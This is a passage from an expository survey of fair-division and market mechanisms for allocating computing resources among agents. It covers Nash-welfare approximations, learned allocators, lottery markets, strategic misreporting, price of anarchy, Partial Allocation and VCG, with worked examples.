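The factor was also a barrier for methods that solve a Fisher market with a limit on how much agents can spend on any one good, and then round the result to whole goods. Feng, Hu and Li (2026), in *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling*, give a constructive proof that the gap between the market's value and the best whole allocation can reach but not exceed e^(1/e). Feng and Li (2025), in *A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations*, reached essentially the same factor for agents with different weights by instead assigning each agent a mixture of whole bundles before rounding.

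In July 2026, *A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm* (Viswanathan, 2026) used this second route to improve on the factor for the first time in over eight years. The usual rounding loses the full e^(1/e) only when nearly every agent is in the position just described, with about a 63% chance of a large good and otherwise only small ones. In that case, the new algorithm hands out the large goods first, then moves small goods from the agents that got a large one to those that did not.

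The improvement is a positive constant but extremely small. Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Easier, but Not Easy*, still give the guarantee as nearly 69%. They get 71% when each agent values every good more than all the goods it ranks lower combined. If the agents also agree on the ranking, as they might for cloud machines of different speeds, a fast method can get as close to the maximum as desired.

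The July result matters more for theory than for markets. An allocation whose product of utilities is close to the maximum may not be envy-free up to one good, so a provider that uses an approximation has to check for envy separately.

### Learned allocators

A provider that runs thousands of similar allocations could instead train a neural network to do them. *FAIRFORMER* (Mascioli, Goyal and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that takes a table of every agent's value for every good and outputs the probability with which each agent should get each good. It treats agents and goods as unordered sets, so their order in the table does not affect who gets what. Training needs no solved examples because it adjusts the network directly to increase the average logarithm of the agents' utilities.

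Each good then goes to the agent with the highest probability for it, and a repair step looks for pairs of agents that fail the envy test. When it finds one, it moves a good from the envied agent to the envious one, choosing the good that increases Nash welfare most. The proof by Caragiannis and colleagues shows that at least one such move increases Nash welfare. Because Nash welfare rises with every move, the repair must end, and in the experiments it never took more than three passes.

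The main test used 10,000 random problems with 10 to 60 agents and up to 60 goods.

| Method | Average share of best Nash welfare | Worst average for any market size |
|---|---|---|
| FairFormer (three trained versions) | 96.6–96.8% | 91.8% |
| Largest sum, then repair | 93.9% | 89.3% |
| Round-robin | 93.7% | 87.2% |
| Envy-cycle elimination | 79.3% | 39.2% |

All four methods produce allocations that are envy-free up to one good. Envy-cycle elimination gives each good to an agent nobody envies, and agents exchange bundles whenever envy forms a cycle. The range in the last row shows that the envy test alone is a poor indicator of efficiency.

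FairFormer's advantage over round-robin is about three percentage points, which is modest given that round-robin needs no training and anyone can follow it. The advantage is larger when a few goods are worth far more than the rest, as may happen with computing jobs. With 10 agents and 20 such goods, a version of FairFormer trained on similar problems reached 98.3% and round-robin reached 87.6%. FairFormer takes at most about three milliseconds for 20 agents and 60 goods, which is fast enough for a live market. But its percentages are not guaranteed, and it assumes that the values in the table are true.

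When agents agree on what each good is worth, a trained network does little better than a simple rule. Yang and colleagues trained a network for this case and compared it with a rule that gives out goods from most to least valuable, each to the agent who has the least so far. Average Nash welfare was the same to four decimal places. When goods arrived one by one in random order, the network averaged 97.01% of the maximum and the rule averaged 96.94%.

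### Lotteries bought with equal budgets

When a good cannot be split, a lottery can divide the chance of getting it. *Multi-Dimensional Matching in Market Design* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a market based on this idea, which the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979. Everyone gets the same amount of play money and uses it to buy probabilities, such as a 60% chance of one good and a 40% chance of another. Prices adjust until the probabilities that people buy for each good add up to its supply, and a draw then decides who gets what.

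Some set of prices always clears this market. If everyone judges a lottery by its average utility, the result is Pareto efficient before the draw. It is also envy-free because everyone has the same budget.

If A and B may each win both goods, the market for chances is the same as the market for divisible resources. At prices of 1.2 for the accelerator time and 0.8 for the feed, A buys a five-in-six chance of the accelerator time, and B buys the feed and the remaining one-in-six chance. Their average utilities are 6.67 and 5, as at the Nash optimum. But in one draw out of six, B gets both goods and A gets nothing, and that allocation is not even envy-free up to one good.

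Hylland and Zeckhauser studied a case in which everyone gets exactly one good, like a place at a school, so each agent's probabilities must add up to 100%. The accelerator time costs 2 and the feed is free, so A and B each buy half a chance of the accelerator time and get an average utility of 5. With a disagreement point of zero, the Nash rule would give A the accelerator time for certain, because the product of their utilities would then be 8 × 4 = 32 instead of 5 × 5 = 25. An equal-budget market may therefore not reach the Nash optimum when each agent can use only one good.

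The market is also hard to run. Computing even approximate prices is PPAD-complete, and this remains true when no agent uses more than four different values. Agents can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the temptation fades in large markets. (No mechanism for this problem can be efficient before the draw, truthful and even-handed between identical agents, as the economist Lin Zhou proved in 1990.)

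### Matching agents to products by their features

Most of these methods require each agent's value for every good, but an agent choosing among hundreds of products may struggle to supply all those values. It can more easily report how much its user cares about price, battery life or sound quality. Irene Aldridge of the trading-system developer AbleBlox designed a matching method that starts from such reports.

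In Aldridge's model, each product has a score for every feature, each agent reports a weight for every feature, and the agent's utility for a product is the sum of weight times score. Each agent gets one unit of one product. Gains again count from the average under random assignment. The method has five steps:

1. Rescale each agent's weights so that they have the same overall size.
2. Find the one combination of features, or *direction*, that captures as much of the products' scores as possible. It often amounts to general quality.
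3. Project everything onto this direction, which gives each product j a single number bⱼ and each agent i a single number aᵢ. Agents with a positive number want more of whatever the direction measures, and agents with a negative number want less.
4. Check feasibility by comparing the number of agents with positive numbers to the number of units with above-average scores. If they differ, stop and report failure.
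5. Sort and match. The most positive agent gets the highest-scoring product, and so on down the above-average products. The most negative agent gets the lowest-scoring product, and so on up.

The check in step 4 assumes that the single direction describes the agents' utilities exactly. Agent i's utility for product j would then be aᵢbⱼ, and its gain would be aᵢ(bⱼ − b̄), where b̄ is the average product score. An agent with positive aᵢ gains only from an above-average product, and an agent with negative aᵢ gains only from a below-average one. Everyone can therefore gain only if the number of above-average products matches the number of positive agents, and the number of below-average products matches the number of negative agents. When everyone does gain, the product of their gains is as large as it can be.

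However, Nash welfare is equally large for any other pairing that keeps positive agents with above-average products, because the same factors are multiplied in a different order. The sorting in step 5 therefore does not affect Nash welfare within the projection, though it does increase total utility.

The true utilities also depend on the directions that the projection ignores. Aldridge bounds the resulting error and proves that the true Nash welfare is close to the maximum if every agent's gain is large compared with this bound. The agents' projected gains can be checked before anyone receives a product.

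Ignoring the other directions also lets agents profit from lying. In Aldridge's example, the first product scores 8 and 0.7 on two features, and the second scores 4 and 5. A shopper values the first product at 6.04 and the second at 6.38, but the method gives it the first because its number is higher than its rival's. By exaggerating its interest in the second feature, the shopper lowers its number, gets the second product and gains 0.34. The rival gets the first product and loses 1.53. The lie works against a version of the method without the feasibility check. With the check, the method would have stopped, because both shoppers have positive numbers and only one product is above average.

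Aldridge's May 2026 version described the method as "distributionally truthful". The later paper calls the same property noise stability and says that it does not protect against deliberate misreporting. Some Nash-welfare rules do protect against misreporting in simpler settings. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that when each agent either wants a good or does not, agents cannot gain by lying, even as a group, if the rule maximises Nash welfare and breaks ties in a fixed way.

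### The simulated headphone market

Aldridge tested the method on an invented catalogue of 24 wireless headphones with six features. Ten of the headphones went on sale, one unit of each, to ten shoppers. Each shopper was a set of weights like those a language model might produce from a user's short request.

Ten fairly ordinary shoppers all had positive numbers, but only six products were above average, so the method reported failure. Aldridge then replaced four of the shoppers with contrarians, who avoid products that offer more of everything. The counts now matched, and total utility reached 99.1% of the maximum. But one shopper, a student on a budget, did worse than under a random assignment, so Nash welfare was zero.

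To compare results in such cases, Aldridge counts any gain below 0.01 as 0.01. By this measure, the product of gains was 0.27% of the best possible. As a geometric mean, the form used for FairFormer's percentages, that is about 55%, which is still poor. The second check had clearly indicated a problem, since the smallest projected gain was 0.26 and the guarantee required 140.8. Trying all 3.6 million assignments took 16.5 seconds and found one in which every shopper gained at least 12.27. A random search through 200,000 false reports the student could have made also found one that would have raised its utility by 33.61.

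The feasibility check passed in 22 of 100 further random markets. The next table shows averages over all 100 markets.

| Method | Average logarithm of Nash welfare | Shoppers (out of 10) worse off than at random |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 6.52 | 5.03 |
| Aldridge's method | 17.37 | 1.56 |
| Shoppers pick in random order | 17.95 | 1.48 |
| Largest sum | 20.01 | 1.28 |

Letting shoppers pick in random order worked about as well as Aldridge's method, and maximising the sum of utilities worked somewhat better. A provider that has the feature weights can calculate every utility and use a standard algorithm to find the largest sum quickly, so there seems to be little reason to project onto one direction unless the market is enormous. Aldridge advises running both checks in every round, searching exhaustively when they fail and the sale is small, and not assuming that agents are honest.

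### When all agents rank the products alike

A smaller example shows why the feasibility check fails so often. Three products have performance and design scores of (7.65, 1.82), (5.45, 3.62) and (3.42, 1.93). Three agents have weights of (8, 3), (6, 7) and (5, 4).

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 66.66 | 54.46 | 33.15 | 51.42 |
| Agent 2 | 58.64 | 58.04 | 34.03 | 50.24 |
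| Agent 3 | 45.53 | 41.73 | 24.82 | 37.36 |

All three agents like product 1 best and product 3 least. Someone has to take product 3, and whoever does gets less than its own average. No fixed assignment can therefore beat random assignment for everyone, and Nash welfare measured from that baseline is zero for all six. The method detects this, because all three agents have positive numbers and only two products are above average. (Aldridge's paper says one product is, but the scores in Aldridge's survey show two. The check fails either way.)

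The choice of baseline causes part of this problem. If gains were measured from having no product, every assignment would have positive Nash welfare, and the assignment with the highest Nash welfare would give each agent the product with its own number. But agent 3 could still reasonably object, since it would get 24.82, while a random draw would give it 37.36 on average.

A lottery with adjusted chances can give all three agents a higher average utility than random assignment, under which each agent has a one-third chance of each product. Agent 1 gains 12.20 by getting product 1 instead of product 2, while agent 2 loses only 0.60 from the reverse change. If agent 1 swaps its whole chance of product 2 for agent 2's whole chance of product 1, its average utility rises by 4.07 and agent 2's falls by 0.20. If agent 2 instead keeps a 3.3% chance of product 1 and hands over a 3.3% chance of product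 3 in its place, both benefit, with agent 1 gaining 2.95 and agent 2 gaining 0.62. Agent 1 can then pass a little of its gain on to agent 3 in the same way, so that all three do better than under random assignment.

The lottery with the largest product of gains uses three of the six assignments.

| Products of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Gains of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 15.24, 7.80, −12.54 | 30.5% |
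| 1, 3, 2 | 15.24, −16.21, 4.37 | 27.8% |
| 3, 2, 1 | −18.27, 7.80, 8.17 | 41.7% |
| Average | 1.28, 1.12, 0.79 | |

Hylland and Zeckhauser's market leads to a different lottery, in which agent 1 gains 2.02, agent 2 gains 1.60 and agent 3 gains nothing. Product 1 costs 1.65, product 2 costs 1.35 and product 3 is free. At these prices agent 3 finds products 1 and 2 equally good value for money, so, like B in the market with divisible resources, it gains nothing from trading.

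These gains are small compared with the stakes of the draw, and whoever draws product 3 still loses more than 12. The odds may not reassure an owner who buys headphones once, but an owner whose agent enters such draws every day can expect the average result over time.

The agents can trade chances only because they differ in how much they prefer product 1 to product 2. Aldridge's projection removes this difference by assigning each product a single number. All three agents would then have the same preferences up to a change of scale, and no lottery could make all of them better off than random assignment.

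## Lying about preferences, and what truthful mechanisms cost

The Nash optimum for A and B depends on what they report, and B can gain by lying. Suppose A reports its true values, 8 for the accelerator time and 2 for the data feed, but B reports 7.5 and 2.5 instead of its true 6 and 4. The provider then maximises 8x(10 − 7.5x), where x is A's share of the accelerator time. This peaks at x = 2/3 instead of 5/6.

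| B's report (time, data) | A's share of accelerator time | True utilities of A and B | True product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 (honest) | 0.833 | 6.67 and 5 | 33.3 |
| 7.5 and 2.5 | 0.667 | 5.33 and 6 | 32 |
| 7.99 and 2.01 | 0.626 | 5.01 and 6.25 | 31.3 |

In the equal-budget market, the first of these lies makes the feed look less valuable, which lowers its price from 0.8 to 0.5. B is still the feed's only buyer, so it saves 0.3 and spends that on accelerator time.

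B does best by imitating A, as the last row shows. But if B overshoots and reports 9 and 1, the provider gives the feed to A, and B gets only 3.75. An agent therefore needs some knowledge of the other agent to profit from lying, and that knowledge is easier to get in a market that runs every few seconds than in one that runs once.

### Three impossibility theorems

A mechanism is *truthful* if no agent ever gains by misreporting its preferences. In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proved that no rule for exchange between two agents can be truthful, Pareto efficient and acceptable to both, meaning that neither ends up worse off than with the goods it brought. The theorem applies to rules that must work for a range of possible preferences, and later versions hold even when all of those preferences are linear, like A's and B's.

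In the example, suppose each agent starts with half of everything. If B reported values of 7.99 for the accelerator time and 2.01 for the feed, an efficient and acceptable rule would have to give it the feed and at least 37% of the accelerator time, which is really worth about 6.24 to B. B must get at least that much when it reports honestly, or it would lie. Likewise, if A reported 6.01 and 3.99, the rule would have to give it at least 83% of the accelerator time, which is really worth about 6.65 to A, so A must get at least that much when it reports honestly. But that leaves only about 5 for B, so no efficient and acceptable rule can give both agents enough to stop them from lying.

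Even without the requirement that both agents accept the result, the only truthful and efficient rules for two agents let one of them take everything.

Jackson and Barbera (1995) showed that truthful exchange rules let agents trade only in a limited number of proportions, which the designer fixes in advance. Such rules stay inefficient however large the economy grows. For example, a provider could give A and B half of everything and let them swap data for accelerator time at two to one. Each agent names the amount it wants to swap, and they swap the smaller amount. A gives up all its data, and the agents end with 6 and 5.5. Neither can gain by lying, because no report affects the rate.

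That result is very close to the Nash optimum, but only because the rate happens to suit this pair. At five to one, A would get a tenth of a unit of accelerator time for its half of the feed, too little for a trade to take place. The provider has to find a good rate without using the agents' reports.

The second theorem concerns lotteries for whole goods when each agent gets at most one. In *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, Zhou (1990) proved that with three or more agents, no rule can be truthful, Pareto efficient before the draw, and equally good for agents with identical preferences. A rule can have any two of these properties. A purely random assignment is truthful and treats identical agents alike, letting agents choose in a fixed order is truthful and efficient, and Hylland and Zeckhauser's equal-budget lottery is efficient and treats identical agents alike.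 With only two agents and two goods, a rule can have all three properties if each agent names the good it prefers and a coin toss decides when both name the same one.

Money does not remove the problem when both sides of a trade have something to hide. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for one seller and one buyer. Aldridge gives the exact conditions: each side knows only its own value for the good, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. No mechanism can then have all four of these properties:

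- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.
- Honesty is each side's best strategy, on average, if the other is honest.
- Each side expects to be at least as well off as if it had stayed away.
- Nobody outside the trade has to pay a subsidy.

A market with many buyers and sellers can remove the incentive to lie about bids by giving up a little efficiency. The economist Preston McAfee's method identifies the worthwhile trades and, if necessary, cancels the least valuable one. When it cancels a trade, the bids from that trade set the prices for the rest, so no trader's bid affects its own price.

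The theorem would apply to owners who resell spare machines to each other, but not to a provider that sells its own capacity at a cost everyone knows, because then only the buyers have private values.

### How much one agent can gain

If truthfulness requires giving up so much, it may be better to tolerate some lying. The *incentive ratio* of a mechanism is the largest factor by which lying can multiply an agent's utility. B's best lie multiplies its utility by just under 1.25.

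*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) lists the known limits on how much an agent can gain by lying in a Fisher market. With linear utilities like A's and B's, a lie can at most double an agent's utility. The same limit applies when an agent needs goods in fixed proportions. When each agent wants to spend a fixed share of its budget on each good, a lie can multiply an agent's utility by at most about 1.44. Some markets reach or approach each of these limits, so none can be lowered.

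These limits hold only if budgets are fixed. When agents bring goods to trade instead of money, a lie also changes what everyone's goods are worth, and Polak proves that the possible gain is then unlimited. In one example, an agent pretends not to want the only good that its partner owns. The price of that good falls to zero, so the partner can't buy anything and the liar gets everything. This example is rather artificial, and the gain can't exceed the number of goods if every agent owns at least a little of every good and wants to spend a fixed share of its wealth on each. With two agents and two goods, the limit is again 1.44, while Polak's example with three goods reaches 1.50. Still, these results are a good reason for a provider to hand out equal tokens instead of letting agents barter.

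*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) finds the same limit of 2 for the Nash rule when a group divides a budget among shared projects, as owners might if they jointly paid for datasets they could all use. Each participant reports only which projects it likes, and its utility is the share of the budget that goes to those projects. In this setting, no truthful and efficient rule can guarantee every participant a utility above zero.

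Aziz and colleagues prove that a participant can at most double its utility by lying under the Nash rule. No rule that meets one of the Nash rule's main fairness conditions has a smaller maximum gain. Under the max-min rule, the possible gain grows with the number of projects, and under two other well-known rules it grows with the number of participants. In simulations of the Nash rule, some participant could gain by lying in nearly every case, but never by much.

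Aziz and colleagues suggest that a low incentive ratio may be enough to prevent lying, because learning what others want and working out a good lie can take more effort than the gain is worth. This argument is weaker for software agents, which can try out lies with very little effort. In Aldridge's headphone market, a random search found a profitable lie for the student. Doubling its utility is also a large gain for an agent bidding for a month of computing time.

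A large market is a better protection against lying. Suppose there are five copies of A, five copies of B and five units of each resource, and one copy of B reports values of 7.5 for accelerator time and 2.5 for data. The four honest copies of B still find accelerator time at 1.2 and data at 0.8 equally good value, and they buy whatever the others leave, so prices do not change. The liar spends its whole budget on accelerator time and gets a utility of 5, the same as if it had been honest, and no other lie would get it more.

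In general, an agent gains by lying only if its lie changes prices. Brânzei and colleagues prove that when one agent in a linear Fisher market changes its report, the total price of the goods that become more expensive rises by at most that agent's budget. If that budget is a tiny share of the market's money, prices hardly change, and at fixed prices honest reporting gets the agent the best bundle it can afford. This protection disappears if many agents coordinate their lies.

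### When every agent lies

A can also lie in self-defence. If A reports 6.01 and 3.99, B can no longer gain much by lying, because it would lose the feed if its first number were higher than A's. Any report that both agents share, from 6 and 4 up to 8 and 2, is a Nash equilibrium as long as the provider breaks ties in a way that suits both. Across that range, A's utility falls from 6.67 to 5 and B's rises from 5 to 6.25.

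All these equilibria are Pareto efficient, so lying here moves utility between the agents without wasting any. In the worst equilibrium, the product of the agents' utilities is 31.25, compared with 33.3 at the Nash optimum. The geometric mean is only 3% higher at the Nash optimum.

The *price of anarchy* measures how far a mechanism's worst Nash equilibrium falls short of the best allocation. Brânzei and colleagues define it as the highest possible Nash welfare (again the geometric mean) divided by the Nash welfare of that equilibrium. For the Fisher mechanism, in which agents report their values and a program computes the market equilibrium, they prove this ratio is at most 2 when utilities are linear.

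The proof compares each agent's equilibrium report with an alternative. Give each agent a budget of 1, and let c be the price, at the Nash equilibrium, of the bundle an agent would get at the true Nash optimum. If the agent had reported values only for the goods in that bundle, the bundle's price would have risen to at most c + 1, so the agent could have bought at least 1/(c + 1) of it. Its equilibrium utility must be at least as high as the utility of that share, or it would have changed its report. Its loss factor, the ratio of its utility at the optimum to its utility at equilibrium, is therefore at most c + 1. The optimal bundles together cost as much as all the budgets, so c averages 1 across agents and the loss factors average at most 2. Their geometric mean can't be higher than their average, so it is also at most 2.

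Some markets come close to a factor of 1.44. In one construction, about 37% of the agents want only one good each. Most of the others each want a good that hardly anyone else wants, and want the first group's goods only slightly. They understate their need for their own good, buy it for almost nothing, and spend the rest of their money on the first group's goods. They gain almost nothing by lying, but the agents in the first group lose 63% of what they need.

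Losses from lying are much larger when agents need goods together. Suppose A's job uses 100 times as much accelerator time as data, and B's job uses 100 times as much data as accelerator time. There is enough of both for each agent to do 99% of the work it could do with everything. Now suppose both falsely claim to need the two resources in equal amounts. Each gets half of everything and does only half the work it could do with everything. If A then tells the truth, B's claim still makes accelerator time the bottleneck, so the price of data falls to zero and A's budget again buys half the accelerator time. A gains nothing from honesty, and neither would B, so neither has a reason to stop lying. With n agents, the worst-case loss is a factor of n.

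The *trading post* is an older mechanism that avoids this trap. Instead of reporting values, each agent divides its budget among the goods, and each good is split among the bidders in proportion to their bids, as in every round of proportional response. In the last example, an agent that competes for the other's main resource has to bid less on its own. At equilibrium, each bids 99% of its budget on the resource it needs most, and both reach the optimum.

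In the Fisher mechanism, an agent can change the price of a good, and the spending of every other agent, without buying any of that good. Brânzei and colleagues say the trading post forces agents to "put their money where their mouth is", because an agent's bid changes only the prices of the goods the agent pays for and leaves other agents' bids unchanged.

| Agents' needs | Price of anarchy, Fisher mechanism | Price of anarchy, trading post |
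|---|---|---|
| Goods replace each other (linear) | Between 1.44 and 2 | At most 2 |
| Goods needed in fixed proportions | n | As close to 1 as desired |

The trading post's limit of 2 also holds for every other concave utility, provided at least two agents want each good. If only one agent wants a good, that agent can keep lowering its bid on the good to win more of another, but it loses the good if the bid reaches zero. The agent therefore has no best bid, and the market may have no equilibrium.

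The trading post is not always better. With the usual values for A and B, in its only equilibrium A bids 0.82 on accelerator time and 0.18 on data, while B bids 0.63 and 0.37. Their utilities are 5.19 and 5.29, and the product is just 27.4. A bids on data because it already spends most of its money on accelerator time, and bidding more there would mostly raise the price it pays. Each agent ends up with some of both resources and loses most of the benefit of specialising. A provider whose customers need processors and memory together should probably use a trading post, while one whose resources can replace each other may do better with the Fisher mechanism.

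In both mechanisms, every Nash equilibrium is proportional, so even if agents lie, each gets at least the value of an equal split at equilibrium. An honest agent in a linear Fisher market is guaranteed this much even outside equilibrium, because it can always afford an equal share.

### Partial Allocation

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, found a truthful mechanism that stays within a constant factor of the Nash optimum without payments. *Partial Allocation* has three steps:

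1. Compute the Nash optimum from the agents' reports.
2. For each agent, compute the Nash optimum that the others would have without it.
3. Give each agent only a fraction of its bundle from step 1, and discard the rest. The fraction is the product of the other agents' utilities in step 1 divided by their product in step 2.

An agent therefore loses more of its bundle the more its presence lowers the others' utilities. Without A, B would get everything and have a utility of 10 instead of the 5 it has at the Nash optimum, so A keeps half its bundle. Without B, A would have 10 instead of 6.67, so B keeps two-thirds. Both end up with a utility of 3.33, and the provider discards 47% of the accelerator time and a third of the data feed. Both agents are worse off than under the equal split, which is also truthful and gives each a utility of 5.

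B cannot gain by lying. Its final utility is its true utility from its full bundle, multiplied by A's reported utility and divided by a number that B can't influence. B therefore does best when the provider maximises the product of B's true utility and A's reported utility, which the provider does if B is honest. If B reports 7.5 and 2.5, its full bundle is worth 6 instead of 5, but it keeps only 53% of that bundle and ends up with a utility of 3.2.

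Each agent keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its utility at the Nash optimum. This follows from proportional fairness. An agent that leaves loses 100% of its utility, so the others' percentage gains can add up to at most 100%. With n agents, the product of the others' utilities rises most if they all gain equally, by a factor of (1 + 1/(n − 1)) to the power n − 1. This factor is 2 for two agents and approaches e as the number of agents grows, so an agent keeps at least half its bundle when there are two agents and never less than 1/e of it.

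The guarantee covers any utilities that double when the bundle doubles, including fixed proportions. With additive values, the result is envy-free as well.

### When the waste is worth it

With n agents, no truthful mechanism can guarantee every agent more than (n + 1)/(2n) of its utility at the Nash optimum. This limit is 75% for two agents and falls towards 50% as the number of agents grows. Cole and colleagues prove it by describing agents who gain from hiding a strong preference.

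Suppose two agents are dividing many goods. Each has a different favourite, which it values about as much as all the other goods together. At the Nash optimum, each gets its favourite and half of the others, which it values at three-quarters of everything. If one agent instead claims to like all goods equally, the Nash optimum for these reports gives it everything except the other agent's favourite. A mechanism that guarantees each agent a share ρ of its Nash-optimal value must then give the lying agent about ρ of those goods, possibly including the same share of its true favourite. To remove the incentive to lie, the mechanism must also give each honest agent goods it values at about ρ of everything. But the agents can't both get more than three-quarters of everything by value, so ρ can't be higher than 75%.

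An equal split guarantees each agent 1/n of the utility it would get from all the resources, and so at least 1/n of its utility at the Nash optimum. For two agents this is half, the same as Partial Allocation guarantees, and the equal split leaves nothing unallocated. For three agents, Partial Allocation guarantees 44% and the equal split 33%, and the difference grows as the number of agents increases.

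If two agents' values each total 10, Partial Allocation gives each agent one-tenth of the product of their utilities at the Nash optimum. This beats the equal split, which gives each agent 5, if the product is above 50. The product for A and B is 33.3, because both mainly want accelerator time. If A valued the resources at 9 and 1 and B valued them at 1 and 9, the product would be 81 and each agent would get 8.1.

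A provider can apply this test automatically, using Partial Allocation when the reports give a product above 50 and the equal split when they don't. This is still truthful for two agents, because a lie can't improve what an agent gets from Partial Allocation or change what it gets from the equal split, and honest reporting already gives the agent the better of the two. With more agents, some may prefer one method and some the other, so this argument fails.

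Partial Allocation is therefore worth the resources it discards when many agents need different things. If ten agents each mainly need a different resource that the others hardly want, removing one agent barely helps the rest, so each keeps nearly its whole bundle. An equal split would give each agent only a tenth of the resource it needs. But if every agent wants only the newest chips, the mechanism discards up to 63% of them with no benefit in return.

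Brânzei and colleagues object that the mechanism can't be used in many real settings because it leaves goods unallocated. This is a strong objection for food or medicine, but a computing provider can use the unallocated capacity for its own work or sell it elsewhere, as long as the agents don't end up getting it.

Cole and colleagues offer a second truthful mechanism, *Strong Demand Matching*, for additive values and goods in very high demand. Their example is the sale of state firms in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s. Over 90% of eligible citizens took part, bidding for shares in 1,491 firms with vouchers that everyone could buy for the same small sum. The mechanism's guarantee depends on the equilibrium prices when each bidder has a budget of 1. Each good's price is divided by that price rounded up to a whole number, and the lowest result is the share of their Nash-optimal value that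 every bidder is sure to get. If every good costs at least 20, this share is above 95%. For A and B, with prices of 1.2 and 0.8, it is only 60%.

### Learning how much to withhold

A provider that does not need perfect truthfulness can withhold less of its resources. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, trained a neural network called ExS-Net to find a compromise between truthfulness and waste. The network takes the agents' reported values, the amounts they can use and the supply of each resource, and divides the resources among the real agents and one imaginary agent, whose share is withheld.

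The training maximises Nash welfare subject to a limit on *exploitability*, the most an agent can gain by misreporting while the others are honest. In each round, the program searches for the best lie each agent could tell, then adjusts the network. If the gains from lying exceed the limit, the program gives them more weight in the next round. The provider can raise the limit to favour welfare or lower it to favour honesty.

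In one simple case, an agent could raise its utility by 17% by lying about its preferences under the ordinary Nash rule. ExS-Net cut such gains by over 80% on average and learned to withhold very little of the resources. It came much closer to the best Nash welfare than Partial Allocation, and it also beat every mixture of Partial Allocation and the Nash rule.

These results look good for a provider with a steady stream of similar customers. But the limit on gains from lying holds only on average, over cases like those in the training data. An agent that searches for exceptions may find a lie that benefits it greatly. Training also requires honest reports, which Zeng and colleagues suggest collecting by first running a truthful mechanism such as Partial Allocation.

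### Paying for honesty

A provider that can charge money can get truthful bids without discarding any resources. The simplest example is a single-good auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. As Aldridge explains, bidding below the true value can only lose a profitable purchase, and bidding above it can only win an unprofitable one.

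The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* rule, or VCG, extends this to many goods. It chooses the allocation with the largest total reported value and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. If A's and B's values are in dollars, A gets the accelerator time and B gets the feed. Without A, B would get $10 of value instead of $4, so A pays $6. Without B, A would get $10 instead of $8, so B pays $2. Each owner nets $2, and the provider collects $8.

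The total value is $12, the most any allocation can produce, but both owners would prefer a free equal split. The provider can't simply refund the payments, because agents that expected refunds would bid as if everything were free.

Because VCG follows the sum rule, it favours owners with more money. If A's owner became rich enough to pay ten times as much for the same benefit, A would get both resources for $10 and B would get nothing. VCG also assumes that agents can pay up to their true values, which a small owner with an urgent job may not be able to do.

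Partial Allocation is equivalent to VCG with the logarithm of each agent's utility as its value. The allocation with the largest total value is then the Nash optimum, and the VCG charge, also in logarithms, corresponds exactly to the fraction of its bundle that an agent loses. A provider can therefore get truthfulness with the sum rule by charging money, or with something like the Nash rule by withholding resources.

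Designers of agent markets have mostly chosen the first option. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses VCG to assign requests to language-model agents with limited capacity. The value of a match depends on the expected quality and speed of the answer, and its cost is lower if the agent still has earlier parts of the conversation in memory. Each client pays the cost of its own request plus the loss it causes to other clients. In experiments, the system cut the average cost of a request by 35%.

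Its truthfulness guarantee covers only the clients, because the system measures the agents' costs itself and assumes the agents are honest. The guarantee also requires the system to find the exact best assignment, since a client may gain by lying if the system only approximates it. The payments from clients also may not add up to what the agents are owed.

### Markets for linked computing services

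Finding the exact best allocation is harder when services depend on one another. A traffic-monitoring service may need a hosted model and processed video, both of which need bandwidth. *Real-Time AI Service Economy* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets in which agents buy such services for tasks that lose value when delayed.

A later version of the study finds that price swings depend on how busy the system is, not on the pattern of dependencies. It compares the patterns at similar loads and is far larger than the early version, with 26,040 runs in one experiment compared with 1,620 runs in the early version. The early version reported that the pattern largely determined whether prices were stable. Prices did not move at all when the dependencies formed a tree, and swung widely when they were tangled. The agents in those runs did not try to lie. Given the later finding, the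 early result should no longer count as evidence.

The pattern does matter for truthfulness. Each shared service limits the total work of all the services that rely on it. In a tree, these groups of services are *nested*: any two are either separate or one inside the other. When the groups are nested, a simple method that accepts the most valuable tasks first always finds the best allocation. A single extra link can make two groups overlap without nesting. With that overlap, the method missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds under heavy load, though it never lost more than 5% of the value.

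That small error was enough to undermine VCG. On the nested patterns, the researchers could not find any profitable lie at any level of scarcity. With overlapping groups and 90 agents, they found one in all ten runs. The best lie gained 0.151 on average and 0.364 at most. (For comparison, an agent in a nested market lost 0.09 by reporting half its true values.)

In a market without VCG payments, where prices rise and fall with demand, agents could gain by lying even on the tree. They could do so in 4% of runs when capacity was plentiful, but in 94% when only a tenth of it was available, which is when the division matters most. The most common profitable lie was to exaggerate values by 10% to 30%. The market adjusts its prices only 15 times and then gives priority to the agents that report the largest benefit at those prices, so an agent that exaggerates gets higher priority.

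Sometimes no prices can balance supply and demand. This never happened in 32,400 rounds with patterns from a well-behaved class, which includes some overlapping patterns, but it happened in about 8% of rounds with patterns outside that class.

Lovén and colleagues propose that a middleman manage the tangled part of the system and sell its output as a single product, so that agents see only a nested market. In the simulations, this made the simple method exact again. But to be safe, the middleman has to promise less than the system can deliver. Under heavy load, the market accepted about 18 fewer units of work per round, out of about 92. In the early version of the paper, they also credited this design with cutting price swings by up to 75%, but in the later version they show that the steadier prices came from averaging the published prices over time.

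## Several agents with one owner, and agents that collude

The calculations so far have treated A and B as the parties to the market. But accelerator time benefits an agent's owner, not the agent itself, and an owner can send more than one agent.

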